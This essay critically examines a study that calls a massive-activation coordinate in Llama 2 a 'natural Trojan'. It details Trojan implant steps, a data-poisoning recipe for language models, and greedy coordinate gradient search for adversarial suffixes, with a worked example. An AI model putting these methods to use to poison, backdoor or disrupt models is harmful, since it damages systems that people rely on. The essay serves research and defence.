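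Such a constant has a plausible use. Attention shares must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to collect for a token still has to put its weight somewhere. Putting it on a token whose contribution is known in advance does little harm, because the rest of the network can learn to allow for it. Sun and colleagues tried building a constant into small GPT-2 models. One model, in which every attention head had an extra learned key and value, never developed massive activations. Massive activations still appeared when the researchers only added a learned constant to the attention output, or when they fixed the extra key and value at zero. This suggests that a harmless place to put spare attention is not enough by itself to prevent massive activations.

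The causal mask may explain why the constant sits on the first token. Every training text has a first token, and it is the only one that all the others can attend to. Full stops and line breaks are also suitable places to store a constant, since they carry little meaning to lose. Sun and colleagues similarly suggest that the large values appear only after a few layers, which would let the model pass on the token's own meaning before they overwhelm it. These explanations fit the pattern, but the researchers did not test them directly.

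On this account, zeroing both values in the fourth layer does damage in all 36 layers that follow. The first token's root mean square drops from 21 to the size of its ordinary values, so those values reach the next block many times larger than usual. The token's key no longer matches the other tokens' queries, and attention that would have gone to the sink presumably spreads over the rest of the prompt. Each later token then receives a mixture of other tokens' contents instead of the usual constant. Setting the two values to their average does no damage because it prevents these changes.

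### Where the value comes from

In Llama 2, the large values appear within a single layer and then stay almost level until near the end of the network. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied such layers in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* and call them massive emergence layers. They found one in each of the ten models they list, always between the second and seventh layers. Llama 2 is not among the ten, so their account of the mechanism applies to it only by analogy.

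The main example is Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Before the seventh layer, the first token's hidden state is about as large as those of other tokens. In the seventh layer, the normalisation step before the feed-forward block gives the first token a larger output than the rest, because its values are concentrated in coordinates with large learned scales. The feed-forward block amplifies this output enormously and adds the result to the hidden state, where it persists through the later layers.

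Shi and colleagues removed each part of the seventh layer in turn to separate the two contributions. Without the normalisation step, massive activations still formed but were much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, large values still appeared in the middle layers but faded in the deeper ones. They conclude that the feed-forward block generates and sustains the massive activation, while normalisation sets its scale. "Generates" seems slightly too strong, since large values still formed without the block.

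The timing of the attention sink roughly fits this account. In Qwen3-4B, the sink is clear in the eighth layer, right after the massive activation appears. But some concentration is already visible in the seventh layer, where the attention block runs before the feed-forward block produces the massive activation, so the activation can't have caused it. Shi and colleagues attribute this earlier concentration to a direction that the first token's hidden state has taken on by then.

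### How well the layers match

In the attack study, the researchers also used Casper to skip a whole layer, passing the previous layer's output directly to the next one, and measured how much this changed the model's answer. The table, which numbers layers from 1, compares the layers that mattered most for harmful prompts with those where massive activations first appear.

| Model | Layer that mattered most | Answer without that layer | First massive activations |
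|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | second | a row of zeros | second layer |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | fourth | a fluent refusal | fourth layer |
| Vicuna, 13 billion | second | a row of ones | fourth layer, if it is like Llama 2 |

The 7-billion-parameter model fits the massive-activation account well. The second layer creates the large values, coordinate 2533 stands out in that layer, and skipping the layer makes the model produce nonsense for both benign and harmful prompts.

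In the 13-billion model, the skipped layer fits the massive-activation explanation, but the outcome does not. If skipping the fourth layer prevented the massive activations, the model should have collapsed, as happened when Sun and colleagues set those activations to zero. Instead it wrote good English. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, it greeted the user and explained that it could not give harmful or illegal answers. The Qwen3-4B experiment makes it conceivable that a later layer supplies large values when the fourth is missing, but nobody measured the hidden states during the skip.

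Zhao and colleagues, in the attack study, interpreted this result differently. They concluded that safety training had taught the fourth layer to recognise harmful requests, and that without this layer the model mistook harmless questions for harmful ones. Their data partly support this. For 25 prompts of each kind, they calculated the kurtosis of the layers' effects, which rises when one layer stands far apart from the rest. It averaged 35.6 for harmful prompts, 6.6 for benign ones and 3.2 for adversarial ones. Massive activations alone don't explain these differences, because a constant that the model needs for every text should make its layer stand out for every kind of prompt.

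Vicuna fits least well. It descends from the 13-billion Llama 2, so its large values should appear in the fourth layer, but the layer that mattered was the second. Further training may have moved them, but the shift would be larger than the one Shi and colleagues list for Llama 3.1 8B, and in the opposite direction. There, the large values appear in the sixth layer of the base version and the seventh of the instruction-tuned version. The link between skipped layers and massive activations is therefore an inference from two matching layer numbers. A direct test would skip the layer, write the two large values back in by hand, and check whether the answer recovers.

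The results for single coordinates also raise a timing problem. In the 13-billion model, coordinate 2100 stood out after the second and third layers, before the fourth layer writes the massive activation. From the fifth layer on, when the large value is certainly present, zeroing any one coordinate hardly affected the answers to harmful prompts. If Casper had simply deleted the massive activation, one would expect the opposite pattern.

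Normalisation may explain why zeroing one coordinate at a time, as Casper does, has less effect than zeroing both. If only the 1,264 at coordinate 2100 is removed, the 781 at coordinate 4743 remains, and the root mean square falls from 21 to about 11. Normalisation then reduces the 781 to about 72 and a value of 0.4 to about 0.04. The first token still has an unusual shape, with one dominant coordinate instead of two, and may still work as a sink. Zeroing both values leaves no dominant coordinate.

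Zeroing coordinate 2100 earlier could be worse if its early value determines whether the fourth layer writes the two massive activations. Removing that value would then remove both activations. This would also fit the scaling test, where the model worked as long as the coordinate stayed above some fraction of its normal value. It is only a hypothesis, which one could test by zeroing coordinate 2100 after the third layer and checking whether the massive activations still appear after the fourth.

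### One ancestor, one index

Vicuna shares coordinate 2100 with Llama 2 because it is a further-trained copy, and later work shows that the massive activations themselves stay in place through such training. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, studied LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. Its 7-billion version builds on Vicuna, which in turn builds on Llama 2. After two further rounds of training, the second of them partly on pictures, the massive activations were still at coordinates 1415 and 2533. For the 13-billion version the researchers give 2100 and 4743. (The 2024 Fudan paper lists the 7-billion pair as 1512 and 2533, and 1512 is probably a slip.)

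The coordinates of massive activations are stable enough to suggest when one model was built from another. Sun and colleagues noticed that Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B both have a massive activation at coordinate 2070, and took this as a hint that Mixtral's developers had started from Mistral's weights. Vicuna is likewise built from Llama 2, so it doesn't count as a separate case from the two sizes of Llama 2 in the attack study. Even those two aren't fully independent, because they come from one company and share a design.

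### What remains unexplained

None of these studies explains why the large values sit at coordinates 2100 and 4743 in one model and at 1415 and 2533 in another. These coordinate numbers may have no meaning, since renumbering all the coordinates of Llama 2 and rearranging the weights to match would produce a model that computes exactly the same thing. Which coordinates end up with the large values could depend on the random initial weights. Training the same model several times from different initial weights would settle this, but none of these studies did so.

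It is harder to explain why training concentrates a large constant in one or two coordinates when it could spread the same constant over hundreds. A model trained that way would have no single coordinate worth attacking. OPT and Phi-4 have massive activations but work almost as well without them, and it is not known what in their design or training explains this.

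## Whether an important neuron is a Trojan

In the attack study, Zhao and colleagues call coordinate 2100 a "natural Trojan". A Trojan, also called a backdoor, is hidden behaviour that someone has placed in a model. An owner who suspects a Trojan looks for the person responsible and for a clean copy of the weights, but neither exists if ordinary training produced the weakness.

### The parts of a Trojan

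The attack study takes the idea of a Trojan neuron from *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018), which illustrates the threat with a self-driving car. An attacker downloads a published driving network, changes its weights so that the car makes a U-turn whenever a special sign stands by the road, and republishes it. The sign is the trigger, the input that sets off the hidden behaviour. Without the sign the car drives normally, so test drives on ordinary roads raise no suspicion.

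A Trojan in this sense needs an altered model, a trigger, and normal behaviour when the trigger is absent. In *ABS*, an overlapping team, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), made the last two measurable. They count an attack as successful if accuracy on ordinary inputs barely drops and adding the trigger to almost any ordinary input produces the output the attacker chose.

### How the 2018 attack uses a neuron

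The attacker in the 2018 work has a full copy of the network but none of its training data. The main example is a network that recognises faces, and a neuron here is a unit in one of its inner layers. The attack has four steps:

1. Choose a neuron, and choose the area of the picture that the trigger will cover, such as a small square.
2. Adjust the pixels in that area, using gradients, until the neuron's value is as high as possible. The resulting coloured patch is the trigger.
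3. Make substitute training pictures. For each person the network knows, start from an average face and adjust it until the network is confident that it shows that person.
4. Retrain the layers after the neuron on pairs of pictures. The plain picture keeps the right name, and the same picture with the patch gets the name of the attacker's target.

The retraining strengthens the connection from the neuron to the target's name. It also weakens other connections to that name, so that the network doesn't label ordinary photos as the target.

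In the main face experiment, accuracy on ordinary photos fell by 2.6 percentage points. The network labeled 95.5 percent of patched photos from its original data as the target, along with every patched photo from an outside collection. The attack also worked on text. A network that classifies sentences as positive or not labeled about 90 percent of sentences containing a five-word trigger as positive.

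Liu and colleagues chose the neuron with the largest total incoming weight from the previous layer, because an input can easily change such a neuron's value. They did not choose it for its effect on the output. In one comparison, the search in step 2 raised the chosen neuron's value from 0 to 107 but could not change that of a randomly picked neuron at all. The finished attack worked on 91.6 percent of patched original photos with the chosen neuron and 47.4 percent with the random one.

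The neuron's effect on the output comes mainly from step 4. To test whether a Trojan survives reuse, the researchers retrained the last two layers of clean and Trojaned versions of an age-recognition network to recognise gender. The patch lowered the clean version's accuracy only from 76.7 to 74.8 percent, but the Trojaned version's from 76.2 to 56.0 percent. The attack leaves the layers up to the neuron unchanged, so the patch should excite the neuron equally in both versions. A clean network can evidently still work when its neuron is driven to an extreme value.

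### Stimulating neurons one at a time

ABS, short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, is a program for finding Trojan neurons in a model of unknown origin. It runs the model on an ordinary picture, sets one neuron to a range of values while holding the rest of its layer fixed, and records the score of every possible label. In the worked example, the neuron's value is 20 for a picture of an aeroplane. Raising it to 70 increases the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2.

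This resembles what Casper does to a language model, but Liu and colleagues treat a strong effect only as grounds for suspicion, because a harmless neuron that detects a distinctive feature of some class can also have a strong effect. For each of the ten most suspicious neurons, ABS therefore searches for a real patch that drives the neuron to the critical value while leaving its neighbours nearly unchanged. This search often fails in a clean model, because a patch that changes one neuron usually changes others too. ABS applies any patch it finds to more pictures, and counts the model as Trojaned only if the patch makes the model give them the same label.

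The researchers tried this on 177 models with planted Trojans and 144 clean ones. In the Trojaned models, the recovered patches worked on at least 77 percent of the test pictures and usually on all of them. Patches for clean models mostly did much worse, but a few reached 80 percent. Two of these resembled antlers and worked much as triggers do, making clean models classify other pictures as deer. Most deer in the training pictures had antlers, so the models had learned to rely on them.

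### A Trojan that produces nonsense

The Trojans in these two works make a model give a particular wrong answer, whereas zeroing coordinate 2100 makes it write gibberish. The coordinate could still be a Trojan, because a Trojan's payload can be gibberish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted Trojans of this kind in language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

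Their attacker cannot change the weights and can only add documents to the training data, for example by putting them on public websites. Each poisoned document starts with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model that trains on enough of these documents learns to produce random tokens after the phrase.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the researchers trained every combination three times from different random starting points.

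To test a model, the researchers gave it the openings of 300 ordinary documents, with and without the trigger phrase at the end, and measured the perplexity of its continuations. High perplexity here means that the text the model wrote looks close to random. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, a threshold they set by looking at the text.

With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which made almost no difference. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016 percent.

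Souly and colleagues tested the models straight after this first stage of training, so it is unknown whether the Trojan would survive the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant. They describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They also tested only simple behaviours, and a more complicated one might need more documents.

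This Trojan looks much like the attack on Llama 2, since in both cases someone adds a string to the end of a prompt and the model writes nonsense. Testing the strings on an untampered model would distinguish the two. The trigger phrase should do little to a model that wasn't trained on the poisoned documents, whereas the suffixes for Llama 2 worked on the model as Meta released it.

### From a strong effect to a Trojan

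The attack study's argument for the label takes up only a few sentences. Written out, it runs:

1. In a Trojaned model, predictions change greatly when something triggers the Trojan neuron.
2. Trojan neurons therefore have a high average indirect effect (AIE).
3. Neuron 2100 has a high AIE.
4. So neuron 2100 acts as a natural Trojan.

The first premise fairly summarizes the 2018 work, and the third is Casper's measurement, but the second has a problem. In the 2018 attack, triggering a neuron means raising its value with a special input. Casper computes the AIE by setting the neuron to zero on prompts that contain no such input. A planted neuron is supposed to do nothing on those prompts, so setting it to zero should change very little.

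*PoTrojan* (2018), another early work on neurons hidden in a model, describes a toy network that reads four bits, which the hidden neuron adds up. Suppose the neuron fires only when all four bits are 1. Zeroing it then changes nothing on 15 of the 16 possible inputs, because it doesn't fire on them. Even if zeroing it changed the output by a full 1 on the remaining input, its AIE over all 16 would be 1/16, or about 0.06. If the trigger were a secret phrase, ordinary prompts would almost never contain it, and the AIE would be practically zero.

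Casper's scaling test would also miss this neuron, because multiplying its value of zero by six leaves it at zero. ABS can find the neuron because it sets neurons directly to chosen values.

If the prompt does contain the trigger, a planted neuron should have a high AIE. But zeroing it would then cut the link between the trigger and the attacker's output, and the model should return to its normal answer. Zeroing coordinate 2100 instead turns a normal answer into gibberish. The model seems to depend on this coordinate all the time, which fits the near-constant massive activation that Sun and colleagues found there.

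Even if every Trojan neuron had a high AIE, a high AIE would not show that a neuron is a Trojan, because other things can have one too. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 also wrote nonsense without its second layer, but Zhao and colleagues did not call that layer a Trojan. They explained it as a layer that does basic processing and also detects harmful requests. They could have given an equally ordinary explanation for the coordinate.

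A Trojan also doesn't have to depend on one neuron. Souly and colleagues only supplied text, and nothing in their method forces the behaviour through a single neuron. ABS assumes that stimulating one neuron is enough to reveal a Trojan, and its developers warn that it may fail against attacks where this isn't true. A scan for single important neurons could therefore flag a clean model and miss a Trojaned one.

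There is also no sign of an implant in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues don't allege one, which is presumably why they use the word "natural". Massive activations also appear in models from many unrelated developers, so tampering would be an odd explanation for this one. The study's wording gets firmer, however. Zhao and colleagues first write that neuron 2100 "acts as" a natural Trojan, but by the end they call it a natural Trojan "found in multiple LLMs".

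### The case for the term

The best argument for the term "natural Trojan" is based on the attacker's perspective rather than the AIE. Someone who wants to break a chatbot doesn't care whether its weakness came from sabotage or ordinary training. If a fixed string reliably makes an untouched model fail, it works as a trigger, and the attacker doesn't have to plant anything.

Other work also uses "Trojan", or the similar term "backdoor", for weaknesses that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined 56 models that nobody had tampered with and found at least one natural backdoor in each. Its detectors found 315 in total, while existing scanners found at most 65. Some of the natural triggers were smaller than planted ones and therefore harder to notice. The attacker it describes searches a clean model for weaknesses it already has.

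*Securing Code Understanding* (2026) applies the idea of natural backdoors to language models for program code, defining them as trigger-like vulnerabilities that arise unintentionally from harmless training data. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on detecting Trojans, has a section on "natural Trojans". It warns that a detector may raise a false alarm over a clean model with such a weakness. The alarm would be false because nobody planted the weakness, but an attacker could still use it.

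This precedent is reason enough not to dismiss the phrase as a contradiction in terms, but it supports a somewhat different claim from the attack study's. In the earlier work, researchers look for an input that changes the behaviour of a clean model, and they use the label only if they find one. The attack study applies the label to a neuron before it reports any suffix.

The likely cause also differs. The 2022 work attributes natural backdoors mainly to the make-up of the training data, from which the model learns to connect a feature, such as antlers, with a class. A near-constant like the one at coordinate 2100 has no comparable feature for a trigger to imitate.

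The suffix fits the label "Trojan" better than the neuron does. It is an input, it works on an unmodified model, and the model behaves normally without it. However, it is less reliable than the planted triggers described above, which worked on about 90 percent of inputs or more. The suffix search failed on most of the prompts it was optimised on.

Security engineers use the word "vulnerability" for a flaw that nobody planted but an attacker can use. The 2022 work compares natural backdoors to buffer overflows, a common programming error that lets an attacker write into memory that was not meant to be exposed. Buffer overflows are called vulnerabilities, not Trojans, and "vulnerability" also seems the better word for coordinate 2100 if some input can exploit it.

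### Four ways to make a model fail

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks partly by the stage at which they happen and the access they require. The table uses these two criteria to compare four ways of making a language model produce nonsense. The second row describes a natural Trojan as defenders of the concept understand it.

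| Case | Who changes what | When | Access | Prompts that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted Trojan | An attacker changes the training data or the weights, and someone later puts the trigger in a prompt | Before the victim gets the model, then again during use | A way to add training documents, or a copy of the weights and a way to pass on the altered version | Those with the trigger |
| Natural Trojan | An attacker changes only the prompt | During use | Usually the weights, to find the trigger; only the prompt, to use it | Those with the trigger |
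| Ordinary adversarial suffix | An attacker changes only the prompt | During use | Usually the weights, to find the suffix; only the prompt, to use it | Those with the suffix |
| Damaged weight | An attacker or a hardware fault changes one or more weights | After training | Write access to the copy that the victim runs | Nearly all, if the weight is vital |

Casper's zeroing experiment is closest to the last row, since it also requires control over the running model and makes the model fail on ordinary prompts without a trigger. An attacker with that much control could stop a chatbot more simply, such as by switching it off. The zeroing result becomes a security problem only if text alone can cause the same failure.

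The middle two rows are almost identical. In 2018, Liu and colleagues could distinguish triggers from ordinary adversarial inputs on the grounds that one trigger works on any input, whereas earlier attacks needed a new perturbation for each. That difference had largely disappeared by the time of the attack study, which cites the July 2023 paper *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

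The way the text makes the model fail could still set a natural Trojan apart. If the suffix makes Llama 2 fail by lowering coordinate 2100, the model has a specific weak point, which its developers could monitor or repair. If the suffix works in some other way, it is an ordinary adversarial suffix, and the coordinate was only the search program's target.

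## How the suffix is produced and how often it worked

Zhao and colleagues built their suffixes with greedy coordinate gradient search, which *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* introduced in July 2023. The search changes a text one token at a time to minimize a number that the model computes. (A "coordinate" here is a position in the text, not an entry in a hidden state.) Whoever runs the search chooses the number, so the same program can serve different purposes.

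Dinh Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, used this method to make models answer from a supplied document. One document stated falsely that the BBC develops macOS. Llama 3.1 kept answering that Apple does until the researchers added 20 optimised tokens to the end of the document. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, extended the method to find text that activates a chosen feed-forward neuron as strongly as possible. One neuron in the open model Pythia-12B responded to "for example" and similar phrases, even misspelled ones. The attack study also targets a value inside the model, but pushes it towards zero.

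### Searching through text

*Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) explains that the usual gradient methods work on pixels but not directly on tokens, because tokens can't be changed in small steps. A program that alters an image can make a pixel slightly brighter, check whether the number it is trying to lower has fallen, and continue in the same direction if it has. But tokens 5,000 and 5,001 on a model's list may have nothing in common, and no token lies halfway between them.

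An attacker can't try every possible suffix, since a list of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 suffixes of 20 tokens. One alternative is to adjust the tokens' vectors in small steps, then replace each vector with that of the nearest real token. But the replacement can undo the gain from the adjustments, as Thompson and colleagues note of earlier attempts.

Greedy coordinate gradient search uses the gradient only for suggestions and then tests some of them:

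1. Run the model on the prompt with the current suffix and compute the loss, the number that the search should lower.
2. Use the gradient of the loss to estimate, for every suffix position and every token on the model's list, the effect of putting that token there.
3. For each position, make a shortlist of the tokens with the best estimates.
4. Make a batch of candidate suffixes. Each differs from the current suffix at one randomly chosen position, which gets a random token from its shortlist.
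5. Run the model on every candidate, keep the one with the lowest loss, and start again from there.

Step 2 cannot use an ordinary table lookup, because a gradient cannot pass through one. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) describes a method in which the program writes each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that token's place, then multiplies the list by the table. This gives the same vector as a lookup, but multiplication has a gradient, so one backward pass yields estimates for all 32,000 tokens at every position.

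Dinh Ho and colleagues use 20 positions and a shortlist of 256 tokens for each. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this reduces the number of possible swaps from 640,000 to about 5,000, and a batch of 256 covers one in twenty of those.

The estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and a swap is a large one. Cardoso and colleagues checked them on 50 targets in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Helpful swaps came almost equally from all parts of the shortlist, but the biggest improvements were concentrated near the top. The search would make little progress without the trial runs in step 5.

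It can also get stuck at a suffix that no single swap improves, even if a completely different suffix would be much better. Thompson and colleagues ran their version 60 times on the "for example" neuron, each time from a different random text. The highest value was 2.4 in the worst run and 10.2 in the best. The attack study's runs lasted 1,000 steps instead of 300, and the extra steps may reduce the spread somewhat. Still, a search may fail even when a working suffix exists.

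### The loss in the attack study

For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the target is coordinate 2100 after the third layer (layer 2 in the study's numbering). The program runs the prompt with its suffix, copies the hidden states after that layer, and sets coordinate 2100 to zero in the copy. The loss is the mean squared error between the copy and the original, which is the average of the squared differences between their corresponding entries.

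Nearly everything cancels. Let h(t, i) be the value of coordinate i at token t and c(t, i) the same entry in the copy, for n tokens and d coordinates. Then

loss = (1/nd) Σ_t Σ_i [c(t, i) − h(t, i)]² = (1/d) × (1/n) Σ_t h(t, 2100)²

The copy equals the original in every coordinate except 2100, where it holds zero, so only that coordinate contributes to the difference. The result is the average squared value of coordinate 2100 over all tokens, divided by 5,120. The division doesn't affect which suffix is best.

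Squaring makes large values count for much more than small ones. Lowering a value from 10 to 9 reduces the sum by 19, while lowering one from 2 to 1 reduces it by only 3.

This reduction assumes that the program makes a new copy for each candidate. Read literally, the published pseudocode makes one copy per step, from the current prompt, and compares every candidate with it. Swapping a token changes the values at many coordinates, so the loss would also penalise those other changes and favour swaps that alter little. The gradient would be the same either way, because the other differences are all zero at the current prompt, and a square has no slope at zero. Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as gradually minimising the value of neuron 2100, which fits better with a new copy for each candidate.

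The attack study's loss doesn't measure the model's answer, so the search could lower the coordinate and still leave the answer sensible. When Dinh Ho and colleagues wanted the answer "BBC", their loss measured how unlikely that answer was under the model, so a lower loss meant progress towards the goal. The attack study's loss takes little compute because it depends on only the first three of the 40 layers, and a program could stop every trial run there.

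### One swap

Suppose a prompt has five tokens: the start-of-text marker, two words of a question, and two suffix tokens. Their values at coordinate 2100 are 6, 3, 2, 4 and 5. The squares add up to 90, so the average is 18. (The division by 5,120 is left out here, and all the numbers are invented.)

The program now estimates how replacing the first suffix token with a token called B would change the loss. Suppose, for simplicity, that token vectors have only two entries. The gradient at this position is (2, −1), so the loss rises by 2 for each unit added to the first entry and falls by 1 for each unit added to the second. The current token's vector is (1, 1) and B's is (0, 3), so the replacement changes the vector by (−1, 2). The estimated change in loss is 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 2 = −4, which would lower the loss to 14.

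The program then tries B along with two other swaps.

| Swap | Estimated loss | Values after the swap | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6, 3, 2, 4, 5 | 18 |
| First suffix token becomes A | 15 | 6, 3, 2, 3, 5 | 16.6 |
| First suffix token becomes B | 14 | 6, 3, 2, 1, 3 | 11.8 |
| Second suffix token becomes C | 12 | 6, 3, 2, 4, 6 | 20.2 |

C has the best estimate but makes the loss worse, so the program keeps B. Replacing the first suffix token also changes the value at the second, because the second token can attend to the first. The causal mask keeps the first three values the same in every row. They add 9.8 to the loss whatever the suffix is, and the attack can work as intended only if the value that matters is not one of these three.

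In the study's pseudocode, the best candidate in the batch replaces the current suffix even if its loss is higher. If the batch had contained only C, the loss would have risen to 20.2. Accepting a worse suffix can help the search escape a local minimum.

### The tests and the results

Each search ran for 1,000 steps with batches of 256, so it tried about 256,000 candidates. Zhao and colleagues ran searches for 25 harmful prompts on each of three models. They then tested whether the suffixes transferred to 25 other harmful prompts and 25 benign ones. They don't give the length of the suffixes or shortlists for this experiment.

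| Model | Success on the prompts used in the search | Transfer to new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 13 billion | 36% | 62% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 24% | 70% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 18% | 66% |

Most searches failed even though the program had full access to the model's weights. The suffixes did much better on prompts that weren't used in the search, though one would expect a suffix to work best on the prompt it was made for.

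The choice of prompts could explain the whole gap for Vicuna, but at most part of it for the two Llama 2 models. The success rates cover only harmful prompts, while half of the transfer prompts were benign and may have been easier to disrupt. If the suffixes broke every benign prompt, Vicuna's overall rate of 62 percent would imply a rate of 24 percent on the new harmful prompts, below its success rate of 36 percent. The same calculation gives 40 percent for the smaller Llama 2 and 32 percent for the larger one, still well above their success rates of 24 and 18 percent.

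More likely, the researchers tried a suffix on other prompts only if it had worked on its original prompt. If they had tried all the suffixes for the larger Llama 2, about four-fifths would already have failed on their original prompt. An overall transfer rate of 66 percent would then mean that many of those failed suffixes worked on other prompts.

The study doesn't report how many suffixes the researchers transferred, but some details suggest it was one per model. The paper uses the singular when it describes testing "the generated adversarial suffix", and its examples include one suffix attached to two different questions. The three transfer rates also correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 50 (31, 35 and 33), although any even percentage would.

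If it was one suffix, how they chose it matters. Suppose nine suffixes had worked in the search and each would break half of all new prompts. On a test of 50 prompts, their scores would vary by chance and the best would typically reach about 60 percent, so choosing the best one on those same prompts would inflate its score. Dinh Ho and colleagues avoid this when they look for one suffix that works on many documents. They search on 20 documents, choose the final suffix by its results on eight of those, and measure success on documents not used in either step.

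Most searches fail, so an attacker needs about three on average to find a working suffix for Vicuna and between five and six for the larger Llama 2. These failures matter little if the attacker can then reuse the suffix on two-thirds of new prompts.

### How much 25 prompts can show

A success rate of 36 percent corresponds to 9 of 25 prompts. With another 25 prompts of the same kind, the count could easily have been 6 or 12. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several ways of calculating the uncertainty in such small samples. The textbook method gave ranges that were too narrow. They recommend the Wilson interval, among others, which contains every true rate p that satisfies

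|0.36 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/25)

A result of 9 of 25 is consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 20 to 55 percent. For the smaller Llama 2, the result was 6 of 25, and the range is 11 to 43 percent. These ranges overlap so much that the results don't establish which model is easier to attack.

The figure for the larger Llama 2 is harder to interpret, because 18 percent of 25 prompts is 4.5. Four successes would be 16 percent and five would be 20 percent, and a true rate from 6 to 39 percent would be consistent with one or both counts. Zhao and colleagues call the figures averages, so they may have tested every prompt twice, with four successes the first time and five the second. The other two rates are also consistent with two tests per prompt.

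Testing each prompt twice would narrow the ranges less than testing 50 different prompts, because if the attack fails on a prompt once, it will probably fail on it again. Bowyer and colleagues make the same point about exam questions that share a reading passage. The transfer rates are somewhat more certain if they come from 50 prompts. For Vicuna, 31 of 50 gives a range of 48 to 74 percent. That range accounts for chance in which prompts the researchers used, but not for how much the rate might change with another suffix.

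The study gives no error ranges, which is common in this field. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks, of which only 16 percent reported any statistics.

### What counts as meaningless

Zhao and colleagues print replies from the larger Llama 2 that are useless in different ways. One repeats an opening bracket over and over. Another consists of single letters in brackets, mostly in alphabetical order. A third begins with a date and a time down to the microsecond, like a line from a computer log.

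These are bad answers, but the study gives no rule for deciding which replies are meaningless and doesn't identify who decided. The rule matters for borderline replies, such as a refusal that becomes incoherent after one sentence or fluent text on the wrong subject. The suffixes contain scraps of program code, so a line from a log might be a reasonable continuation of the prompt, although it doesn't answer the question. With 25 prompts, reclassifying one reply changes the success rate by four percentage points.

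Other researchers have used a perplexity threshold to identify gibberish. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted a Trojan that makes a model write random characters. They counted a reply as gibberish if its perplexity under a separate model, Llama 3 8B, was above 100, which roughly means that Llama gave the average token a probability below 1 percent. Souly and colleagues used a similar rule for their random tokens.

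This works for random text but fails for repetition. Suppose a reply consists of 20 identical brackets. The judging model might give the first a probability of 1/1,000, the second 1/10, and, once the pattern is established, each of the other 18 a probability of 0.95. The reply's perplexity would be about 1.7, much lower than that of ordinary English. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) also uses the example of a token repeated 20 times and concludes that perplexity is probably not a useful measure of such text. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) also found surprisingly low values for text stuck in a loop.

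Repetition therefore needs its own test. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) takes a stretch of 32 words, which contains 29 overlapping four-word sequences, and calculates the share of sequences that repeat an earlier one. The stretch counts as repetitive if that share is at least 0.30. If each bracket counts as a word, 32 identical brackets score 0.97, because 28 of the 29 sequences are repeats.

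But the reply with the letters would also pass this test. It runs "(b))(c))(d))" and so on, so any four neighbouring symbols include exactly one letter. No letter occurs twice, so no sequence of four symbols does either, and the score is 0. The pattern is also easy to predict, so its perplexity is probably low.

| Reply | Perplexity above 100 | Repeated sequences of 0.30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | caught | missed |
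| One bracket, repeated | missed | caught |
| Bracketed letters in order | probably missed | missed |
| Fluent text on the wrong subject | missed | missed |

*LoopGuard* (2026) measures the share of different tokens in a reply and how far a compression program can shrink it. Both measures would do better on the reply of letters, which has only eight different symbols among its 25. Both would still miss a fluent answer to the wrong question, which only a reader can catch.

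Dinh Ho and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read every answer in full and judge it by a written rule, because simpler checks had counted answers that named the BBC only to reject it. One of the researchers then labelled 2,265 answers without seeing the model's verdicts. Their agreement was 0.957 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

Arawjo warns that even high agreement doesn't make it safe to run statistics directly on a model's verdicts, because its remaining errors may all be in the same direction. The remedy is to have people label some of the answers and use those labels to correct the rest. In the attack study, people could have read every reply, because carrying over one suffix per model produced only 75 replies for each model.

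Interpreting the rates also requires a baseline, the share of prompts on which a random string of the same length would cause nonsense. Dinh Ho and colleagues tested a random suffix of 20 tokens and their search's starting text, the letter x repeated 20 times. Zhao and colleagues report no such test. Strange input doesn't always lead to strange output. In *Talking Nonsense* (2024), gradient-guided searches produced gibberish prompts that made models write specific, coherent text. The baseline for Llama 2 may therefore be close to zero, in which case the search would account for nearly all of the 18 to 36 percent, but it would have contributed very little if random strings did almost as well.

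## Whether the suffix works through the neuron, and why it transfers

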